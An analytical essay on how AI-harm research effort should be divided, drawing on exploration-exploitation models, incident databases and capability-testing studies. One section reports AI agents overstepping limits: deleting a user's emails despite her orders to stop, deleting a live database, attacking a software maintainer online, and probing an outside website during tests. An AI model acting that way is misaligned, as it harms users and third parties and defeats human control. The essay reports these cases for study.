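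The difference, 0.43 units, is the value of information. It is small because the forecast changes the plan only when the harm turns out to be small, and even then the change averts only 0.85 more units. If one of the five team members spent a year on the forecast, the team would avert 4.7 fewer units that year and would need more than eleven years of similar decisions to make up the loss. Likewise, a better estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has little value, for this purpose, to people who would do the same work whatever the estimate was.

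How often someone can use a discovery also matters in the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with different payout rates, which she can learn only by playing. With each pull, she may win money and she learns more about that machine's payout rate.

Suppose one machine pays £1 on 55% of pulls. The other's rate is unknown and could equally well be anything from zero to 100%, so her best estimate is 50%. With a single pull left, she should play the familiar machine. With two pulls left, she should try the unknown one first:

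- Half the time it pays. Her estimate of its rate rises to two-thirds, and she plays it again.
- Half the time it doesn't. Her estimate falls to one-third, and she goes back to the familiar machine.

A player who tries the unfamiliar machine first can expect 0.50 + ½(0.667) + ½(0.55), or about £1.11, from two pulls, compared with £1.10 from playing the familiar machine twice. The advantage of exploring grows with the number of pulls. By the same reasoning, a team with ten years of funding should explore more than a team with one. If the decisive years of AI will be few, there are fewer pulls left, which favours acting on what people already know, though higher stakes may favour exploring anyway.

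March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, describes the same choice between improving present returns and learning something that improves future ones. He lists three complications: new options may appear, the odds may change, and the odds may depend on what other people choose. All three arise with AI, because companies release new models and alter old ones, and criminals adapt to defences. A team's findings from last year may therefore not apply to the model people use now.

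### Why organisations drift towards what they know

March uses "exploitation" neutrally, to mean refining and applying what an organisation can already do, and "exploration" to mean search, experiment and play. An organisation that only explores runs many experiments but develops few of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a second-best way of working.

James March thinks organisations tend to favour exploitation too much, because its returns are "positive, proximate, and predictable", while those of exploration are "uncertain, distant, and often negative". A team that does familiar work gets results and improves with practice, which makes the work more rewarding. Eventually it may become so good at an inferior activity that switching to a better one, at which it is a beginner, looks like a mistake.

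His distinction doesn't match the two camps in AI. Auditing a tenth hiring program with a familiar method is exploitation, and so is running a familiar test for dangerous abilities on a tenth model or raising a benchmark score by another point. An ethnographer who studies how an AI system affects nurses' work in a hospital is exploring, even though any harm she finds is already happening.

March illustrated the danger with a simulation in which reality consisted of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Fifty people began with random beliefs about these facts, and the organisation's official beliefs, which he called its code, began neutral. In each period people adopted some of the code's beliefs, while the code moved towards the majority view among those whose beliefs were more accurate than its own. Nobody could check reality directly. He ran each version 80 times.

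The organisation knew most when its code was updated quickly from the beliefs of members who were slow to adopt the code, because members who conformed at once had no different beliefs left to contribute. March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every period. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone had come to agree and could no longer adjust. When each member had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, accuracy held at a moderate level. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was new to the organisation.

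March's simulation contains no data about real organisations, and he called it one of his "little models". It still gives an AI institute a decent reason to hire some people who disagree with its view of what matters, since the facts in its field keep changing. It doesn't show how much the institute should spend on either priority.

March also modelled competition for first place, which can favour exploration instead. Against a single rival, a higher average performance is always an advantage. As the number of rivals grows, finishing first depends more on an occasional outstanding result, so an organisation may do better by taking risks that lower its average. Several AI companies racing for the lead therefore have a reason to explore, but they are looking for advantages over their rivals, not necessarily for harms.

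### How a scientific community spreads its members

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked whether scientists who each reason well will divide their effort sensibly across a field when no manager assigns them to problems. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. Taking X-ray photographs is more promising than building models by guesswork, so every chemist chooses X-rays. If X-rays happen not to work for this molecule, the whole community fails.

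Kitcher gave each method a "return function", the chance that it succeeds with n people working on it. In his simplest version this is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly the method responds to more people. This is the same shape as the explorers' formula above. If two methods can't both succeed and N people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

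n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The community should divide its effort between the two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. That is likely if the community is large (high N), the methods respond quickly to added effort (high k), or one method is not much more promising than the other (p₁ close to p₂).

In an invented example, ten chemists are divided between X-rays, with p₁ at 0.6, and model-building, with p₂ at 0.3. As in the earlier example, each additional chemist removes 30% of a method's remaining room for improvement. The formula gives 5.97, so six chemists should use X-rays and four should build models. Their combined chance of success is 76%, compared with 58% if all ten used X-rays.

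Kitcher then imagined chemists who cared only about winning a prize. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, each chemist compares the methods by dividing each one's chance of success by the number of people using it, so a method becomes less attractive as more people join it. With the numbers above, eight prize-seekers settle on one method and two on the other, and they have a 72% chance of success. This recovers most of what was lost when the chemists had the purer motive.

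In science, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this priority rule spreads effort efficiently where any success after the first brings society little extra benefit.

Finding out that a model can design a toxin is a discovery of that sort, unlike much of the work on immediate harms. A second team that audits hiring software in another country may help thousands of other applicants, but it will get little credit because it wasn't first. If so, academic credit draws people towards new findings more strongly than is warranted for reducing harm. March described the opposite drift inside organisations.

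Kitcher's and Strevens's results depend on scientists knowing a lot about one another. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project with equal rewards. When all the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, they divided themselves well between the two projects. When Muldoon and Weisberg reduced how far each scientist could see from about 24 units to 12, most worked on the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few of the colleagues working on the easier project overestimates how much she would add to it.

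AI safety and ethics researchers who seldom read each other's work may make the same mistake, although it isn't obvious which group has the easier project. Muldoon and Weisberg also doubted that anyone could know a project's chance of success in advance. For example, the phlogiston theory of burning was wrong, so it had no chance of explaining chemical reactions, however likely its supporters thought it was to succeed.

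Credit doesn't always go to whoever was first, either. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, simulated 100 scientists who heard of discoveries through their contacts, so well-connected people often got credit for what others had found at the same time. The community began with the best split, 70 people on the better programme and 30 on the other, but quickly moved away from it as newcomers went where people like themselves got credit. Under the paper's formulas, the best split succeeds about 92% of the time and putting all 100 people on the better programme succeeds about 91%, so a community can be far from the best division and lose very little.

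### When discoveries come too late to use

Finding a harm helps only if people can still act on it, and the Collingridge dilemma is that they often learn of it too late. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) blamed the loss of control on how deeply a technology becomes embedded in society and the economy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the knowledge comes late because an early technology is still changing, and many of its effects become evident only after people have put it into products and used it widely.

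This gives a reason to explore early. If a year's delay in the example meant that people could avert only half of the hidden harm after finding it, the first explorer would be worth 2.25 units, barely more than the fifth person working on known harms.

Early exploration can't find everything, however. Testers can discover before release that a model is good at hacking, but not what will happen to a profession that relies on the model for ten years. The dilemma is therefore worse for AI's gradual social effects than for many of its dangerous abilities.

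Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could reverse or correct once they knew more, rather than rely on better prediction. For example, a hospital can keep some staff in practice at working without its AI system. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Keeping such options open also takes effort, which the example with five researchers leaves out. The approach is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing on a forecast, but they have to keep up the effort every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

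### What the models leave out

When both kinds of work are useful and have diminishing returns, these models support a mixture, with each new person going wherever one more person adds most. They don't support an equal split or any other fixed ratio, because the right ratio depends on how the returns to each kind of work change as more people join, which for AI is mostly guesswork.

The curves also conceal disputes about values. The same figures could represent a hidden harm of 30 units or a harm of 15 that someone counts double, perhaps because it would fall on the worst off, so two planners could agree on every fact and still choose different splits. Someone who thinks no benefit elsewhere can make up for violating a person's rights would refuse to add the columns together at all. Kitcher did his calculations for scientists with a shared goal, and acknowledged that the problem is more complicated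 without one.

Salaries, grants and chances to publish also influence what researchers work on, and companies pay for some exploration because it is profitable. If three outside explorers shared everything they found, another explorer would add only 1.5 units, and the team of five should assign everyone to known harms. But a company looks mainly for abilities it can sell and may not share what else it finds, so a public team would be unwise to count the company's explorers as its own.

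Exploration can also cause harm, for example when someone publishes a new method of attack. If each explorer caused more than 2.5 units of harm on average, the team with a hidden harm of 15 units should send nobody to explore.

This calculation assumes that the team stays at five. Kitcher's own calculations also fixed the size of the workforce, though he called doing so "surely unreasonable". If a worrying discovery led the government to pay for a sixth researcher, that person should explore, adding 3.15 units. Two people would then be exploring instead of one, and four would still be working on known harms. If the public instead lost interest after a fruitless search and the team shrank to four, the best split would be three people on known harms and one exploring.

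## What records of harm from deployed systems show

In the example with five researchers, everyone knew how much harm each task would avert. Nobody has figures like that for real AI systems. The closest substitute is the incident database, which is compiled mostly from news coverage.

### How a case becomes an entry

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether an AI system played a large enough part in the event to include it. They group all reports about one event under a single incident number, so fifty articles about one robotaxi crash count as one incident. This practice goes back to the database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020).

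The editors also search for cases themselves. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backwards. An entry can appear years after the event, as with a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 that entered the database in mid-2026.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that is almost entirely automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI has led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then classify each article, and the event gets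 the most common label. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can be counted several times.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies its labels broadly, so they need careful reading. In early December 2026 it listed Elon Musk's warning that AI might cause human extinction as a hazard, and a lawsuit over Google's AI tools in American schools as an incident, though the harm was still only alleged. A fake photograph that started a rumour about two South Korean actors dating counts as one incident, and so does a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations.

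Ranking cases by severity would help, but people disagree about severity too. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's cases. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the harm in ten cases. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was weak and ten cases is a very small sample.

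### The counts in 2026

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The pace has since increased. Editors added 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025, about the same in each of the next two quarters, and 148 from May to July 2026. By mid-November, the latest ID was 1828, roughly 210 higher than at the end of July.

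The OECD's monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened its entries for actual harm and merged duplicates. They kept 6,129 incidents, when the OECD was listing about 17,600 entries.

Atherton sorts the AI Incident Database's new cases by theme. The table combines his groupings for May to July with those in his *AI Incident Roundup* for the previous quarter.

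| Theme | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political manipulation and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual images and sexualised harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 9 | 11 |
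| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Policing, public services and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Employment, pricing, profiling and gambling | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **109** | **148** |

Atherton warns readers not to treat the sizes of these groups as measures of how often harms occur. For example, 14 of the 25 political cases from May to July concern Kosovo. Without his search there, the category would have shrunk from 16 cases to 11 instead of growing to 25.

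### More use, more reporting or more harm

A rising count of recorded AI incidents can mean that more people use AI, that journalists and editors report more of what goes wrong, or that each use has become more dangerous. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use a method from epidemiology to separate these explanations. They estimate how many people were exposed to a possible harm and how much harm occurred in each of two years, then compare the growth in exposure and harm.

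Mengesha and colleagues work through the example of Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that rate to their estimates of weekly American users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often a chatbot responded badly, by encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Their estimate was about 60% until July 2025 and about 8% by the end of the year.

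| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By these estimates, total harm grew because use grew, even though conversations became safer on average. The databases would have given a different impression. Matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD's monitor. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

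The estimate depends heavily on one company's assessment of its own product, and other chatbots may have improved less. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two, they estimated a 59% chance that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling, and a 10% chance that both were rising. In the remaining cases, they couldn't tell.

Incident records can't show whether the risk to each person from deepfake scams or cyberattacks is rising, because attackers don't publish how often they try and few people report failed attempts. Scams are the largest group in the AI Incident Database, so the trend in risk is unknown for its most common kind of case. Reporting can also distort the trend in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI inflates the counts, while journalists lose interest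 in failures that have become routine. It says under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that much of the increase in reported incidents comes from growth in AI coverage generally.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

The best-known case is the lawsuit against OpenAI that Carlini described, in which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide in April 2025. In messages quoted in their complaint, Adam considered leaving a sign so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT asked him to keep it out of sight. In another message, it offered to help him write a note to his parents.

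The messages, if authentic, show what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't prove that he would have lived without it, which is much harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could fail but said the model behaved safely in almost all such conversations. In September 2025 it announced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, restrict how ChatGPT responds, and be notified if it detects acute distress. Seven more suits with similar allegations followed that November.

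At the end of 2025, ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users. If OpenAI's 0.15% still held, more than a million people a week were having conversations like these, while the databases contain a few dozen cases at most. Most of those people would presumably have been in distress anyway, and a chatbot may have helped some of them. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis would subtract any harm that chatbots prevent, but nobody has a good estimate of how much they prevent.

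### Sexual images without consent

Causation is much easier to establish with sexual images, because making and circulating the image is itself the harm. Recent cases in the AI Incident Database include fake nude pictures of schoolgirls in Tasmania, Texas and Illinois. A man in Egypt was reportedly convicted of blackmailing a relative with fabricated sexual content. Two American men face allegations under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent.

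Whether the companies are responsible is more contested. New Mexico's justice department has sued Elon Musk and his companies xAI and X, alleging that their chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored repeated warnings. The OECD's entry on the case includes an automatically written explanation with the phrase "ignored warnings demonstrate a failure". This presents the state's allegation as fact before any trial, and a researcher who relied on such entries would overstate what anyone had proved.

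Authorities have responded with more than lawsuits. New York shut down 12 deepfake pornography sites in September 2026, and an EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect in December. Counting incidents is a poor way to judge whether such measures work. Mengesha and colleagues think sexual deepfakes are now common enough that population surveys would measure them better.

### Discrimination and error in automated decisions

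Amazon's hiring program, which rated women lower, is incident 37 in the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems*. The company reportedly developed it between 2014 and 2017, then abandoned it. The evidence came from media reports about an internal project. If such a program rejected a woman, she would have had no way to know.

Newer cases have the same difficulty. In one, job applicants allege that Eightfold AI's hiring tools scored them in secret. In another, Meta's AI-assisted layoffs allegedly selected a disproportionate number of employees who were on protected leave. Proving either claim would require data on everyone the system assessed, and the companies hold that data.

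Mistaken arrests are easier to document, because the person knows about the arrest and can show they were somewhere else. A Tennessee woman reportedly spent months in jail over a North Dakota fraud case after a facial-recognition error. The American Civil Liberties Union, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in which American police relied on the technology. Publicity can also lead companies to improve their systems. Allmendinger and colleagues point to AI companies that narrowed the differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those differences.

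Institutional decisions, employment and pricing together account for 13 of the 148 new cases from May to July 2026, about 9%. The AI ethics community has studied discrimination in such decisions longer than any other harm. The share is probably small because people seldom find out that a program has treated them unfairly. Funders who based their budgets on these counts would give far more to work on scams, whose victims usually discover that their money is gone.

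### Harms that used to be speculative

The databases now contain small examples of people losing control of AI. For years, those who doubted the importance of this risk could say that it had never happened. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Another agent reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on something else. A third allegedly published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains free software, after he turned down its contribution.

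In 2026, OpenAI published a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved, and some cases affected systems outside the company. Anthropic reported unintended actions during testing. In late October, agents that the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that had not agreed to take part.

These cases weaken the argument that nobody can study loss of control because there is nothing to observe, but they are poor evidence of a coming catastrophe. An agent that keeps deleting emails after its user tells it to stop may have mishandled the instruction, which is very different from planning to prevent people from switching it off. The damage so far has mostly been lost files, exposed data and wasted time. Still, people who want to protect current users and people who fear much more capable agents can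 now investigate some of the same incidents.

### What the records leave out

Incident databases are biased towards sudden events with an identifiable victim. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that these databases probably under-count harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion. Such harms can rarely be traced to a particular day. The paper also found that none of the records contained a child's own account. They all came from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms.

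People whom journalists don't write about are also missing from the records, especially outside the English-speaking world. The AI Incident Database would not include the Kosovo cases if Atherton had not looked for them, and he can't do that for every country.

Companies know about some failures of their AI systems that nobody else knows about. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect detailed records about their own systems, but outsiders can't analyse them or hold the companies to account. Near misses are particularly likely to stay private. The database includes one allegation of harm from withheld information, that ChatGPT had flagged violent conversations before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 and OpenAI did not alert the police.

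The law does little to make these records public. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found mandatory reporting of AI incidents only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. The two American laws apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so a biased hiring decision would not have to be reported under them. None of the three laws requires the reports to be public.

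Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether another legal duty fills the gap. Companies that register with America's financial regulator must tell investors about risks that could affect their investment decisions. The researchers used language models to compare 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved, and checked the models' labels against a human's. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

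The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democracy. In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that its parent company's filings had disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and the filings had disclosed no matching risk. More incidents match when the risk categories are broader, but 26% had no match even when the researchers counted the disclosure of any AI harm.

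No database can count harms that haven't happened. The hazards recorded by the OECD come closest, but many of them are warnings by well-known people, so their number depends partly on which people speak to the press. The absence of an AI-caused human extinction from the records is also very weak evidence about how likely one is, because nobody would be alive to read a record of it. Comparing thousands of present harms with zero catastrophes therefore can't show which deserves more attention.

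### The visibility gap

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that influential governance agendas, such as those of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, have overlooked harms that researchers have already documented. They say both concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes, which drew attention away from urgent social problems and created what they call a "visibility gap".

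One review covered 167 papers on the risks of large general-purpose models, published up to October 2023. It sorted the risks into 14 categories and three levels: harm to individuals, to society and to the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. Others covered privacy, misinformation, the treatment of workers and the use of natural resources.

The review is good evidence that researchers had raised these concerns before the summit. It is weaker evidence of a gap between those concerns and the governance agendas, because it did not measure the agendas in the same way. It also included many preprints and used the papers only to show which concerns people had raised, so the number of papers on a harm is weak evidence of how common or serious that harm is.

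*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 U.S. federal documents from 2020 to January 2026. These documents addressed security, robustness and governance more often than most socioeconomic and environmental risks, though other laws may cover what they omit. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) likewise finds that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about harms to people.

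Both findings support the claim that social harms get less official attention, but neither shows that concern about existential risk displaced them. Security and robustness are mostly about whether existing systems work and resist attack, which matters to a hospital as much as to someone worried about extinction. The corporate filings have a similar gap, probably because companies have to disclose only what matters to investors. Even if lawmakers stopped discussing extinction, Google would have no duty to tell its shareholders about the harm to the Turkish newspapers unless that harm threatened its profits.

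## What open-ended testing of AI systems finds, and what it costs

Testers can sometimes find a failure before it appears in an incident database, but they have to search for it, because even the people who build a large AI model don't know everything it can do.

### Why developers don't know what their models can do

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic explained why in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They drew their evidence from models that are now long obsolete, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, but their explanation has held up better.

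Developers begin training a language model by making it predict text, and they call the measure of its errors the loss. As they add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the loss falls according to a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power reduces it by about the same proportion. A company can therefore estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it, which makes a large investment much less risky.

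But nobody can predict from the loss which tasks the model will manage. GPT-3 versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues found similar jumps in tests of language understanding and programming. They compared the problem to forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day's weather.

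Part of the jump may come from the scoring. A three-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rose from 20% to 43% and then to 93%, its score on whole answers would go from under 1% to 8% and then to 80%. A fairly steady improvement can therefore look sudden. Someone who measured single digits might have seen the jump coming, but only if they had thought to measure the ability at all.

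A model accepts almost any input, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 to tell adventure stories. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any topic, so the game in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

### How people find out

Ordinary users do much of the searching. They discovered that some models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" or couldn't tell whether 0.9 or 0.11 was bigger (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025, *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*). In November 2026, Google opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the best models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

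AI systems have many imaginative users, but these users mostly ask for things they expect to work. Researchers at the Anthropic Institute analysed 207,049 research sessions with Anthropic's model Claude and found that scientists used it most where it already performed well, not on the problems they called hardest (Business Science Daily, *AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026). Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. These patterns resemble the drift towards exploitation that March described. Criminals who discover a useful trick also have good reason to keep it secret. Most users can try a model only after its release, when a failure can already hurt someone.

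Benchmarks are easier to repeat, and their results are easier to compare, because every model answers the same questions. But as Lu and colleagues point out, benchmark creators can't include what they haven't thought of. The best models also eventually answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, after which it can measure little further progress.

Experts can probe AI systems more freely than benchmarks allow. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, founder of the testing organisation METR, describes starting from a threat model (an account of how AI might do serious harm) and designing the experiment that reveals most about it. Generic benchmarks often aren't designed around such a threat. But expert probing is slow and depends on skill. A participant in Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing* calls getting abilities out of language models "art rather than science",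 and another says testers can't be very confident that an ability they failed to find is absent.

A test that finds a capability is much stronger evidence of what a model can do than a test that fails to find one. Testers who get a model to break into a computer have shown that it can, but if they fail after a week of trying, a more skilful team might still succeed. A regulator who hears that a model "could not" do something dangerous should ask who tried, for how long and with what tools.

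### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu and colleagues tried to automate what curious users do. Their system gives one model the role of scientist and another, or the same one, the role of subject. It works as follows:

1. The researchers start an archive with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
2. In each round the scientist receives a random sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks in computer code, with instructions and a method of scoring. It checks the code for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how easily the subject copes.
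3. Software finds the most similar tasks already in the archive. The scientist compares them with the new one and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. If there is a single correct answer, code checks for it; otherwise a language model acts as judge.
5. The system records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as failure modes.
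6. After thousands of rounds, software groups similar tasks together. The scientist then writes a report that picks out surprising results and summarises the subject's strengths and typical mistakes.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled both roles for 5,000 rounds. It produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 groups and cost about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

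About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of tasks to find. The results also depended on which model acted as scientist. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over that role, with GPT-4o still the subject, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists.

Lu and colleagues also asked people to check the results. Participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Measured against human judgement, the automatic scoring had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 combines the proportion of answers passed by the system that people also passed with the proportion of answers passed by people that the system also passed. When the system made mistakes, it tended to pass wrong answers. It also agreed with people less on tasks they rated very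 difficult, which is a serious weakness for safety because many dangerous abilities are difficult.

One of the paper's own featured examples illustrates the danger. Lu and colleagues present GPT-4o's description of a solid object, based on three flat views, as a surprising success. But GPT-4o described a flat-based pyramid as 3 units high from base to apex and 5 units high in total, which is impossible because these are the same measurement.

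The method is cheap. The $300,000 that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees needed for a single study would pay for three million of these tasks. But the tasks have no connection to people's lives. Forgetting the third instruction doesn't matter much in a task about a dog, but it is serious if that instruction concerns a patient's allergy, and it takes someone who knows how a hospital uses the model to recognize this. Lu and colleagues tested only single exchanges of text, and they advise using their method to supplement existing safety tests.

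### What people had found by late 2026

Some of the most impressive discoveries are in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for moving fluids. It also mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model that helped to produce it.

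Most sciences have no such quick check. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in Britain and the United States and examined about 15 million exchanges with Google's model Gemini, along with records of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

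Nearly half of the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). They reported spending a lot of time checking AI's output and leaning towards safer questions. AI has done less to speed up laboratory work (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*), and Gamble describes a gap between what researchers can predict and what they can confirm. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. Google, which sells the tools, led the study, but the reported backlog is harder to dismiss as advertising.

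Computer security has the same problem, with higher stakes. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

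The restriction gave defenders a head start of only about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In November the security firm VulnCheck published a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% of these were marked as fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

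Each repair protects every user who installs the update. Until a reported flaw is fixed, users remain exposed, and an attacker with a similar model may find it too. Many maintainers are volunteers, so an extra month of their time might now prevent more harm than an extra month of searching. In the example with five researchers, finding a hidden harm was enough to avert it. That is clearly not true here, so a planner who copied the example would put too many people on exploration.

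### Humanity's First Exam

Models that help to prove theorems still get easy questions wrong. To find out how often, Kelly and colleagues at Google began with social media posts in which users had shared models' elementary mistakes. They grouped such mistakes under 23 skills and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

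The finished exam has 544 questions, in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave it to 18 models, and these are the results for the best five:

| What counts as success | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| A correct answer on a single try | 96–98% |
| At least one correct answer in four tries within a family | 100% |
| Correct answers every time, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5–92.4%, averaging 85.8% |

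Most benchmarks report something like the first two rows, so they measure what Kelly and colleagues call the ceiling of a model's performance but not the floor. The gap between the two was 80 percentage points for the weakest model. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

Small error rates add up quickly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four questions in a row right 89% of the time, but twenty in a row only 54% of the time. An agent that must complete twenty steps without a mistake could therefore fail nearly half its jobs despite an excellent benchmark score. The exam probably understates models' reliability on ordinary easy questions, because it consists of questions that some model had already got wrong.

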